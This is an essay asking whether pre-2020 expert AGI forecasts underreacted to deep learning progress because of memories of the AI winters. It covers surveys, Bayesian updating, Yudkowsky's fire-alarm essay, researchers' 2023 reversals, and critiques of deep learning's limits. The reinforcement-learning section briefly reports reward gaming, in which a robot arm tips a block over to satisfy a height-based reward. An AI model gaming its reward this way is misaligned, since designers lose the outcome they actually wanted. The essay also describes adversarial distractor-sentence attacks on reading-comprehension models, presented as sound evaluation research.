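# Were the Long AGI Forecasts Made Before 2020 Biased by Memories of the AI Winters?

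## What researchers forecast before 2020, and what underreaction would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Since the 1950s, researchers have been guessing when it will arrive. These guesses are called timelines, and they are usually given as the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. In surveys of AI researchers between 2012 and 2019, the median answer mostly fell between 2040 and 2060, and machine-learning researchers in particular put AGI about forty years away. Many researchers have since said that their forecasts were too late.

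People disagree about why researchers gave such long forecasts. One explanation is that AI researchers had seen their field's earlier promises fail and remained cautious after caution was no longer warranted. On this account, they expected things to stay much as they were and would not extrapolate the growth of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Others answer that long forecasts were reasonable given the evidence at the time, that respondents thought so little about the question that their answers were barely forecasts, or that the long dates may still prove right.

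### Promises and winters

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and belief in it fall after researchers fail to deliver what they promised. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicting in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress around 1978. Historians usually date the first winter to the mid-1970s, after a damning report by James Lighthill in Britain and new limits on military research money in the United States. The second came in the late 1980s, when the market collapsed for expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by following hand-written rules. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*,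 published in Communications of the ACM, that companies that bought these systems found they had to hire new experts to maintain them.

The term "AI winter" predates the second winter. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference panel at which Drew McDermott of Yale described an "AI Winter" as a worst case he thought unlikely, in which the startups fail, the money goes, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." His colleague Roger Schank told the same audience that he had once expected to finish some of his work in ten years, but that those ten years had passed and he now thought fifty might not be enough.

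Muehlhauser has the impression that the failure of the early hype "stuck with the field thereafter". Haigh, who also wrote *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM, doubts that the 1970s were a winter. Membership of the main American interest group for AI nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, from 1,241 to 3,500. Haigh suspects that any cuts most hurt a few elite laboratories, whose people later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. Haigh's doubts matter more for the history than for the forecasts, because a memory can make people cautious even if it is inaccurate.

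### The surveys

Pessimism was easy to find by the 2000s. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published those answers in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), alongside a larger survey of their own from 2012 and 2013. They wrote to attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. They coined the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to avoid phrases that respondents already linked with particular camps, and defined it as machine intelligence that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical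 human."

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly. In their 2016 survey, HLMI exists once machines, without human help, can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The term has generally had this meaning since. They invited every author from the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, to take part.

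Two more surveys followed before 2020. In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed attendees at three AI conferences. They avoided the term AGI and its synonyms, and instead asked when AI could do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do. In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, again surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors, using a definition that required slightly less than "every task".

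| Survey | Who answered | What had to be possible | Median for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups (31% of those invited) | A machine that does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040; 2050 among the most-cited authors |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 NIPS and ICML authors (21%) | Machines that beat human workers at every task, on quality and cost | 45 years as a fitted aggregate; 40 years as a plain median |
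| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 attendees of three AI conferences (40%) | AI systems that together do 90%, or 99%, of paid human tasks | 25 years for 90%; 50 years for 99% |
| Zhang and colleagues, late 2019 | 296 NeurIPS and ICML authors (20% replied, before exclusions) | Machines that together do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 |

The familiar summary that experts put human-level AI forty years away best fits the second and fourth rows. The 2040 figure from Müller and Bostrom was less than thirty years away when they collected it. It also relies on attendees of the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies and had chosen to work on human-level AI. The hundred most-cited authors gave 2050.

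Definitions also affect forecasts, but not consistently. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do about 90% of paid tasks and got a date of about 2043. A year later, Zhang and colleagues asked about slightly more than 90% of economically relevant tasks and got 2060. Part of the gap may be due to who was surveyed, since one of the three conferences in the 2018 survey was devoted to human-level AI and its attendees gave shorter timelines. The forecast date hardly changed between the two surveys of NeurIPS and ICML authors, even though the definition was loosened from every task to nearly every task and AI had progressed quickly in the three years between them.

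Machine-learning specialists were not the only experts to give long forecasts. In a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which Grace and colleagues cite as a check on their own, AI experts gave a median of 2061 and roboticists 2065. Walsh also asked several hundred readers of an online article about a poker-playing program, who said 2039, more than twenty years sooner than the experts. The gap is consistent with experts knowing how hard the problem was, but also with their remembering too well how often they had been wrong.

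*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says that surveys of researchers may overrepresent those who are optimistic about the field. If so, the samples leaned towards short timelines, which makes the long dates even more striking.

### Forty years or forty-five?

Later writers cite two different headline numbers from the 2016 survey, and both are correct. One is 45 years, which Grace and colleagues calculated from three points supplied by each respondent, such as the number of years until a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through each person's points to estimate that person's probability of HLMI by each future year. They then averaged the curves, and the average reached 50% in 2061, 45 years after the survey.

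The 40-year figure is a plain median, calculated without curves. It comes from *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the fuller account by AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, and covers only the respondents asked for the number of years until a 50% chance. The aggregate also includes the other half of the sample, who were asked for probabilities at fixed dates, a wording that drew later forecasts.

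The same answers also appear in print as 2057, which is roughly the plain median converted to a calendar year, and as 2058, which comes from Zhang and colleagues' re-analysis of the 2016 data. Their method takes the median of the fitted curves' parameters, whereas the original took the mean of the curves. A difference of a few years between two figures quoted for 2016 is therefore not evidence that anyone changed their forecast.

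The large shift in forecasts came after 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) used the same definition and averaging method as the 2016 survey. It reports a median of 2060 among the researchers surveyed in 2022, one year earlier than the 2016 median of 2061. In October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, the median among 2,778 respondents was 2047.

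### Wrong, unreasonable, and biased by the winters

Forecasts dropped by thirteen years in little more than a year, which makes the earlier ones look bad. A forecast can be bad in several ways, which people often conflate when they argue about the long forecasts.

Suppose HLMI arrives in 2032. Then the 2016 median was wrong by at least a quarter of a century, in the plain sense that the thing came long before the year the median named. It does not follow that the forecasters were unreasonable. Their aggregate gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years, that is by 2025, and a 50% chance by 2061. So it left real probability for the early 2030s, and events to which a careful person gives 15% do happen, about 15% of the time. (None of the median dates in the table has come round yet, so even the charge of being wrong rests on a view about what the next few years will bring.)

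To show that a forecast was unreasonable when it was made, one has to argue that the evidence available to researchers in 2016 already pointed to an earlier date. Later events can only suggest where to look for that evidence, because the accuracy of a forecast doesn't establish whether the reasoning behind it was sound. A person can lose a bet on a fair coin, for example, without having made a mistake in reasoning.

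Unreasonable forecasts have many causes. One respondent may have spent thirty seconds on the question, another may never have seen a chart of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model), and a third may have remembered the 1980s and discounted anything that sounded like a boom. Only the third was biased by memories of the AI winters. Identifying that bias requires evidence about the researchers themselves as well as their forecast dates, such as evidence that those with the most reason to remember the winters gave the longest forecasts.

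Underreaction means moving a forecast less than the available evidence warrants, whatever the cause. Two possible causes are anchoring and status-quo bias. Anchoring, which *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) brought into the study of judgment, means starting from a salient number or memory and adjusting too little away from it. Here the anchor might be the memory of a broken promise or the widely quoted forty-year figure. Status-quo bias is the tendency to expect more continuity than the evidence supports. A researcher whose programs have fallen short of human ability for a whole career may expect the next decade to be like the last.

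### A worked example

"Less than the evidence warrants" has an exact meaning if one is willing to put numbers on the evidence. Take a forecaster who gives 10% to the statement "deep learning will reach AGI within 25 years." Then some striking results come in. The forecaster judges that such results had an 80% chance of appearing if the statement is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so they are four times likelier in the first case. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

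new odds = old odds × 4

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/(4 + 9), or about 31%. That is the correct answer given the starting probability and the reading of the evidence. The statement is still more likely false than true, but its probability has roughly tripled.

A second forecaster starts in the same place and sees the same results, but gives them half their proper weight. The natural scale for weighing evidence is the logarithm of the odds, because updating on that scale is addition. Full weight would add the logarithm of 4. Half weight adds half of that, which is the same as multiplying the odds by the square root of 4, or 2. The new odds are 2 to 9, or about 18%. This forecaster has underreacted by thirteen percentage points, despite moving in the right direction, nearly doubling the estimate, and perhaps feeling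 open-minded.

The second forecaster's 18% could reflect either underreaction or a correct update from different assumptions. Someone who started at about 5% and updated perfectly would also end at 18% (odds of 1 to 18, times 4, are 2 to 9), as would someone who started at 10% but thought the results only twice as likely if the statement were true. The first of these people disagrees with the 31% forecaster about the starting point, and the other disagrees about the strength of the evidence. The second forecaster agrees with the 31% forecaster on both but gets the arithmetic wrong, and so is the only one who has underreacted by their own assumptions. A survey that collects one date per person cannot distinguish these cases, so the few respondents whom Zhang and colleagues managed to survey twice are more informative than their number suggests.

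People do make this error in the laboratory, up to a point. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people signals about which of two equally likely possibilities was true, and varied the strength of the signal over sixteen levels. When the signal was right at least two times in three, people moved too little. When it was right less than three times in five, they moved too much. The authors fitted a curve to the answers:

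perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Four-to-one evidence has a strength of 1.39, and the curve turns that into about 1.13, as if the evidence were only three to one. Applied to the forecaster who starts at 10%, it gives roughly 26%. So the average subject in this experiment would fall short of 31%, though by much less than the forecaster who gives the evidence half weight.

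That result doesn't transfer directly to AI researchers, because the evidence on deep learning arrived in pieces over years, not as one clean four-to-one signal. If the same evidence is split into five equal pieces, each about 1.3 to 1, then according to the curve, a person would overrate every one. A forecaster who registered all five separately would end near 37%, above the correct figure. But Augenblick and colleagues also found that people pay too little attention to how many signals they have seen, which would lower the forecast. In betting and options markets, they found that prices moved too much when the outcome was far off, as AGI was for a researcher in 2016, and too little when it was close.

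General psychology is therefore not enough to predict which way the forecasters of 2016 would err. The direction depends largely on how strong the evidence from deep learning already was, and on whether researchers saw it as a few large surprises or a long series of small ones.

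## The case that the long forecasts underreacted

On this view, AI researchers in the 2010s already had the evidence to expect AGI sooner than they did, and they discounted it because their field had embarrassed itself before. That amounts to three claims:

1. The forecasts were too long on the evidence then available. Someone who knew in 2016 what the survey respondents knew, and weighed it properly, would have given more probability to early dates.
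2. The lean was systematic. Researchers erred towards late dates for a reason many of them shared, so averaging hundreds of answers did not cancel the error.
3. Memory of past failure caused the lean. Without the AI winters, the same researchers looking at the same results would have given shorter forecasts.

The strong version of the view needs all three. The weak version is only that the forecasts were too long and that researchers shared the error, whatever its cause. Several eminent people have said since 2023 that they were wrong, but they mostly explain the error without mentioning the winters, so their testimony supports the weak version at best.

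### From broken promises to "decades away"

The strong version of the case has to connect the failures of the 1960s to a questionnaire answered in 2016. The connection, pieced together from several people's accounts, begins when bold predictions such as Simon's and Good's fail and the people who made them lose standing, along with their colleagues. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was a graduate student in Edinburgh when Lighthill's report came out. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024), he recalled that Britain had no AI jobs by the time he was writing his thesis, and that his fellow student Mark Steedman had to take a job in psychology.

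Anyone who keeps making bold predictions is then easy to ignore. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was one of the few who foresaw how far neural networks would go. In *On being wrong about AI*, published in December 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained why Kurzweil's forecast had not impressed him. Kurzweil also gave dates for much else, including 2045 for a "Singularity", and they seemed to Aaronson too precise to come from any sound method. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, commented under the post that he had the same trouble, because some of Kurzweil's predictions seemed to rest on little more than exponential curves, yet Kurzweil's record was better than his own.

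"Decades away" became the respectable answer. A researcher who predicted AGI in ten years and was wrong would be remembered for the mistake, as Simon is, but a forecast of fifty years couldn't be checked until after the researcher had retired. Senior researchers were also concerned about the field's reputation, and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, was publicly warning against hype in 2013.

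Researchers who have seen promises fail will also want to see a working system before they believe new ones, and until then they don't extrapolate from the systems they have. Hinton gives an example from the 1970s, when Lighthill and the AI researcher John McCarthy disagreed about whether programs that manipulate symbols could ever be efficient enough. Hinton thinks both assumed that computers would not get a million times faster. A hundredfold or even a thousandfold gain would have sounded plausible. Given that assumption, he says, Lighthill was completely right.

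The later steps of this chain don't depend on the earlier ones. A researcher who has never heard of Lighthill may still say "decades away" because it is the safest answer in front of colleagues, and may still ignore trends out of habit. So evidence that researchers were cautious in public or waited for demonstrations supports the weak version, but doesn't show that the winters contributed to either behavior.

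### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

The best-known account of this caution is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, announced it in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The essay starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Students in groups tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried, so they all looked calm to one another.

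Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is rather weak evidence of fire. It works because everyone hears it at once and knows that they can leave without looking foolish. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. Signs would come, but people would always be able to argue about them, and nothing short of a running AGI would make it common knowledge that it was time to worry.

Aaronson recalls thinking in 2014 that someone could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying it and assumed they had a good reason that he didn't know. So their silence affected what he believed as well as what he was willing to say in public. Researchers who answered the surveys alone had no audience to fear, but they may still have taken everyone else's calm as evidence.

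The essay also gives examples of experts who didn't realize a technology was close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks that experts in this position report how far away the goal feels with the tools they have. He thinks AI researchers do the same when they say that they don't know how to build AGI, that their own work is painfully hard, and that their systems look stupid up close. All of that could stay true until shortly before AGI arrived.

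These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because Yudkowsky chose technologies that did arrive soon. He grants that people also said "decades" when it really was decades. The cases can support doubts about how informative an expert's "fifty years" is. If experts who can't see how to do something are equally likely to say "fifty years" whether it is two years off or fifty, the likelihood ratio is one, and their saying it shouldn't move anyone's forecast in either direction. That would be a reason to distrust the 2016 median, but not to think that the right answer was earlier. Fermi's case is weaker still, since he had left a 10% chance that it would work.

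Yudkowsky's evidence about AI researchers is mostly one anecdote. At a conference, after a panel of famous researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the most modest feat they were sure AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two people tentatively offered answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50 or 60%, and a paper soon reported 70%.

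He concluded that the panelists had "no models" of progress to support their confidence, and that they said AGI was far away partly to win approval by deflating hype. They may have been silent only because a careful person can need a minute to think about an unfamiliar question, especially in public. But anyone sure of what AI won't do in thirty years should have some idea of its limits over the next two.

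The essay gives the strong version less support than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky mentions "all the historical bad feelings about AI winters caused by hype" as one of the social barriers to saying that AGI is near, but he offers no evidence that those feelings lengthened anybody's forecast. He also warns against hindsight, which makes the past look predictable because we now know which signs mattered. That warning applies to anyone who says the evidence of 2016 plainly pointed to an early date. Yudkowsky didn't say so himself; he thought people could rarely time such developments more than a year or two ahead, and he later disputed Open Philanthropy's attempt to forecast AGI by extrapolating computing power.

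His prediction about the alarm has only partly held up. Katja Grace (2021), lead author of the 2016 survey, disputed it before ChatGPT existed. According to the summary of her argument in *Beyond fire alarms*, people came to take climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons seriously without any single moment at which worry became acceptable, and partial signals can have much of the same effect as an alarm. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed a letter calling for a six-month pause, and the median forecast for HLMI fell by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That looks much like an alarm, although it did not produce agreement. In December 2023 Aaronson reported that many of his academic colleagues were still confident that language models would soon plateau.

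### The reversals of 2023

In March 2023 Hinton told CBS News that until quite recently he had thought "it might be 20 to 50 years before we have general purpose AI", but that he now thought it might be 20 or less, according to the University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI*. When he left Google in May, he told the New York Times he had thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away. Obviously ...", a remark also quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*. By then he tentatively estimated 5 to 20 years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

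Hinton's two descriptions of his old view differ slightly. In the second, about two months after the first, the near end of the range was 30 years instead of 20, and the far end was open. People reconstruct their past beliefs, so a remembered forecast is weaker evidence than one written down at the time. Both versions are close to what the surveys found, so his old view was probably typical.

Hinton changed his mind for technical reasons. *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) reports that he had thought neural networks trained on text were powerful but inferior to the way people handle language. In 2022, when Google and OpenAI built systems using much larger amounts of data, he came to suspect that what goes on in them "is actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain." Sara Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm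 on AI* gives two more of his reasons: the models have far fewer connections than a brain but hold perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, and every copy of a model can immediately receive what any other copy learns.

Hinton's long forecast rested on a belief that computer models were weaker than brains. His case doesn't fit well with the claim that memories of failure were to blame. He lived through the British winter, but he remembers nearly everyone in Edinburgh telling him that neural networks were nonsense, and they turned out to be wrong. His career had taught him to distrust the field's pessimism, yet he still thought AGI was decades away. But he now extrapolates the way the underreaction view says researchers should have done earlier. He told Metz to compare AI now with AI five years ago, then "take the difference and propagate it forwards."

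Yoshua Bengio, who also helped to create deep learning, described a larger change in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* in August 2023. He had thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and now expected it in "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him more than its mistakes. GPT-4 then showed progress on deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was furthest off. Another reason was his own research, as he had spent over two years on a new method that he thought might close the remaining gap.

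One detail in Bengio's account supports the underreaction view more than any of the confessions do. He thought the design of these systems had probably not changed fundamentally, and that they just had more computing power and longer training on more or better data. If those increases were enough to change his mind in 2023, someone who had been watching them all along could have started to change theirs sooner, though they may not have been able to predict what the increases would make possible.

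Bengio blames psychology, but not memories of the AI winters. He says he had built his career and identity around AI being useful and found it comfortable to look the other way. He also found it hard to feel threatened because his laboratory's systems were so incompetent compared with people. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about researchers judging by their own difficulties. Bengio said on a WNYC Studios programme that a marginal group had foreseen what was coming, while most AI researchers had not expected such competence so soon.

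The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had to revise his forecast the most. In a June 2023 interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he had expected it to take "hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind" came close to human level. He traced this to the computers he knew around 1960, on which the slightest typing error could ruin a program. Programs then succeeded at chess, Go and translation, one after another, and the beliefs he had built on that early experience began to collapse. Of these accounts, his comes closest to anchoring on a memory. But he was remembering how rigid early computers were, not the field's broken promises, so his account doesn't fit the AI winter explanation well.

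### What Dylan Matthews got wrong

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews dismissed the people who took AI seriously. After attending a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, he wrote in Vox that much of the talk had been about AI risk, and that the movement was in danger of neglecting poor people and animals for the sake of a technology that didn't exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) writes, "Eleven years onward, it is extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong."

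He blames two habits. He trusted mainstream institutions to notice anything important, and reasoned that if AI were a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings as climate scientists did, and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He also disliked anything that sounded like "futurism". He could think about self-driving cars because companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outsmart a person took too many leaps of imagination. These habits are the later steps of the proposed chain, yet he had no career in AI to protect and no reported memory of its failures. His case suggests that people can wait for a finished demonstration without having been through an AI winter.

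Matthews is most impressed by people he met at the conference who bet their careers on AI. One of them, Chris Olah, went on to co-found Anthropic and more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. But people could make that bet without a short forecast. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years, and someone who agreed with them exactly could have decided that a 10% chance of something so large was worth a career. Matthews seems to see this, since he faults himself for dismissing the possibility and not for failing to share anyone's particular view.

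Matthews now gives the AI-risk community's predictions much more weight, citing accurate forecasts for 2025 that two of its members, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, made at the end of 2024. They mainly erred by underestimating AI companies' revenue. But one-year forecasts made in 2024 are weak evidence about whether the arguments of 2015 were sound, and singling out a group after its big prediction has come true makes its record look better than it is. Matthews also now works for Open Philanthropy (since renamed), which he was already covering as a journalist in 2015. He admits that this kind of speculation has gone badly before, and he still doubts predictions of 30% annual economic growth.

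### What an admission of error proves

All of these people say, in one way or another, that they were wrong, but that doesn't mean they were unreasonable. Aaronson makes this argument in his own defense. He regrets telling Yudkowsky in 2009 that human-level AI might plausibly be thousands of years away, but he writes that "I don't know of any principle by which I should've predicted what happened". Even in 2023, nobody understood deep learning well enough to say which abilities would appear at which scale. Yudkowsky was right to take the prospect of human-level AI seriously, but he seems to have expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to intelligence, and Aaronson thinks his own doubts about that were justified.

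Misha Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, went further in a comment on the post. He wrote that around 2010 researchers thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that the theory implied such progress was impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. The theory misled them, but forecasters who relied on the best theory available weren't ignoring the evidence, and they had a reason for a long forecast that was unrelated to Lighthill or expert systems.

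The number of reversals adds little evidence of bias either, because Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter were all reacting to the same few systems, released within months of one another. A systematic bias would push everybody's errors in the same direction, but so would a shared surprise at language models, even if each person had reasoned well. Similarly, every forecaster in a city can have good reason to give snow a 10% chance, and they will all look wrong if it snows.

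Aaronson accepts some of the blame. He had thought that "for all I know, thousands of years" expressed radical uncertainty, but he says that in practice he had demanded proof only from people who expected dramatic change, not from those who expected things to stay the same. That is status-quo bias, and it would have been a fault in his reasoning whatever happened next. His account is therefore a better argument for the weak version than apologies are.

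He also says he changed his mind "sometime during the pandemic", when he first saw an empirical case that a revolution in generative AI was imminent. He then put up with confident people telling him that GPT-3 was no different from a chatbot of the 1960s. So there was enough evidence to persuade a sceptic well before ChatGPT. But the pandemic began in 2020, after all four of the surveys that produced the long forecasts.

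## The limits of deep learning from 2015 to 2019 as a case for long forecasts

A researcher who answered the last of those surveys in late 2019 could have defended a date like 2060 without mentioning the AI winters. Over the previous four years, psychologists and machine-learning researchers had published many papers on what deep learning couldn't do, most of which supported their criticisms with experiments. If those papers justified long forecasts, the underreaction view is wrong in its first claim, that the forecasts were too long given the evidence at the time.

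According to the argument from limits, HLMI is a long way off because it would have to do something today's systems can't, such as learn a new game in a few minutes. That isn't enough to support the conclusion, because a test of today's systems gives the same result whether someone will fix the fault next spring or nobody will fix it for forty years. A forecaster also needs some idea of how hard the fix is.

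### Nearly a thousand hours of Frostbite

Neural networks needed far more practice than people. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) measured the difference with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. In 2015, Google's DeepMind laboratory had published results for DQN, a network that learned 49 Atari games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN matched or beat human level on 29 of them, but it was bad at Frostbite, where the player has to plan several jumps ahead.

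DQN practised Frostbite for 200 million frames, about 924 hours of play, and replayed each frame about eight times. It still scored less than a tenth as much as the professional gamer who set the human standard after about two hours of practice. Better versions followed within about a year, and one reached 96% of the gamer's score, but they still learned slowly. Another version scored below 3.5% of the gamer's score after two hours, 46% after 231 hours, and eventually 83%, where random play would have earned 1.5%. Two of the authors then tried the game themselves. After watching a couple of minutes of expert play on YouTube, both beat the gamer's average within twenty minutes of practice.

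A person who knows the game can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or touching every ice floe exactly once, whereas DQN would have needed retraining. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* compares this way of learning to playing a board game with a friend who explains the legal moves but not the goal, so you lose for weeks before barely winning.

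A reviewer objected that the contest was unfair, because people come to a new game with years of experience of other problems and DQN started with none. Lake and colleagues agreed, replying that people never start from scratch, "and that is the secret to their success." On this account, AI lacked a way to bring prior knowledge to a new task. They proposed that machines should have an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, and should build causal models of what they see. They left open whether engineers would have to put these abilities in by hand or networks could learn them from earlier tasks.

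### Reinforcement learning and the 30% failure rate

DQN used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Many people thought reinforcement learning was the most promising route to AGI. Alex Irpan (2018), who worked on robots at Google Brain, explained in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* why it so often disappointed them. He wrote that whenever people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time.

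Irpan's first complaint was that the systems needed too much practice. Rainbow, the best Atari system of the day, needed 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to match people on the median game, while most people pick up these games in a few minutes. Training was also unstable. Irpan ran one program ten times on a very simple task, balancing a pendulum, changing only the random numbers between runs. Three of the ten runs failed, a rate he said counted as working.

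The reward was another problem, because a program pursues whatever its designers wrote down, which may not be what they wanted. One team wanted a robot arm to pick up a red block and stack it, and rewarded the arm according to the height of the block's bottom face. The arm learned to tip the block over instead. When Irpan looked for practical uses of the method, the best he could find were two projects at Google. Where the method had succeeded, the program could usually practise almost without limit, and the reward was clear and hard to cheat, like winning or losing at Go.

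But his figures also show that one of these limits was shrinking quickly. In 2015 DQN failed to match people on the median game even after 200 million frames. By 2017 one successor needed 70 million and Rainbow needed 18 million, so the requirement had fallen at least elevenfold. At that pace, the two hours that the professional gamer had would have been enough by the early 2020s. Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the easiest savings may have come first. Still, anyone who used the 83 hours to judge how much progress was left to make had reason to consider how fast that number was falling.

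### Fooled by one sentence

Progress in language looked better when measured by benchmark scores. On SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, the best system in 2017 had an F1 score, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with the correct ones, of 84.7%, compared with 91.2% for people. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) suspected that the systems were matching keywords. To test this, they added one sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled the question but had no bearing on it. They made this sentence by changing the question's key words, attaching a made-up answer and turning the result into a statement, which paid workers then tidied up.

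One model correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. Jia and Liang then added a sentence about the jersey number of a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model answered "Jeff Dean". Adding sentences like this lowered the average score of sixteen published models from 75% to 36%. When the added text could be ungrammatical and its words were chosen to do the most damage, the average score of the four models tested fell to 7%.

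The 36% slightly overstates the problem, since Jia and Liang tried up to five sentences on each question and kept the one that did the most harm. With a single sentence picked at random, the sixteen models averaged about 47%. People lost only 3.4 points under the same conditions, far less than the models did. More than two years later, *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) reported that models that did well on SQuAD were still not robust to such sentences.

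The reading systems failed to react to changes that mattered. Image classifiers had nearly the opposite fault, reacting strongly to trivial changes. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, collected the best-known cases in his 2018 critique, *Deep Learning*. Classifiers had mistaken lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Researchers had known of this weakness since 2013, and Marcus wrote that four years of work had produced no robust solution.

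### Outside the training data

Marcus listed ten limits in all, and thought many of them came from a single one. Neural networks could fill in the gaps between examples they had seen but couldn't go beyond them. In his simplest demonstration, from 1997, he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks copied the even numbers they had seen and some they hadn't, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network would return 14. An odd number ends in a 1 in binary, and the networks had never had to produce a 1 in that place. Adding more units or layers made no difference.

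Networks had grown far larger by 2017, but Brenden Lake, who led the Frostbite paper, and Marco Baroni found a similar failure in the recurrent networks then used for language. These networks did well when the test resembled the training data but failed "spectacularly" when they had to combine familiar parts in new ways. Researchers at the company Vicarious found a similar problem in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall. A successor to DQN had learned to play the game, but it failed when they moved the paddle to a different height.

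In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the Google researcher François Chollet turned this complaint into a test. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" skill with enough training data. He cared about how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He ranked systems by the kind of novelty they can handle, from new examples of a known task, through unforeseen situations within a broad field such as driving, to entirely new tasks. Machine learning research, he wrote, had focused on the lowest of these levels since the 1950s.

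Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of 1,000 puzzles. Each shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old ones helps little. People could solve most of the puzzles without practice. Chollet wrote that ARC did "not appear to be approachable by any existing machine learning technique", deep learning included. He expected a solution to come from program synthesis, in which software searches for a short program that fits the examples.

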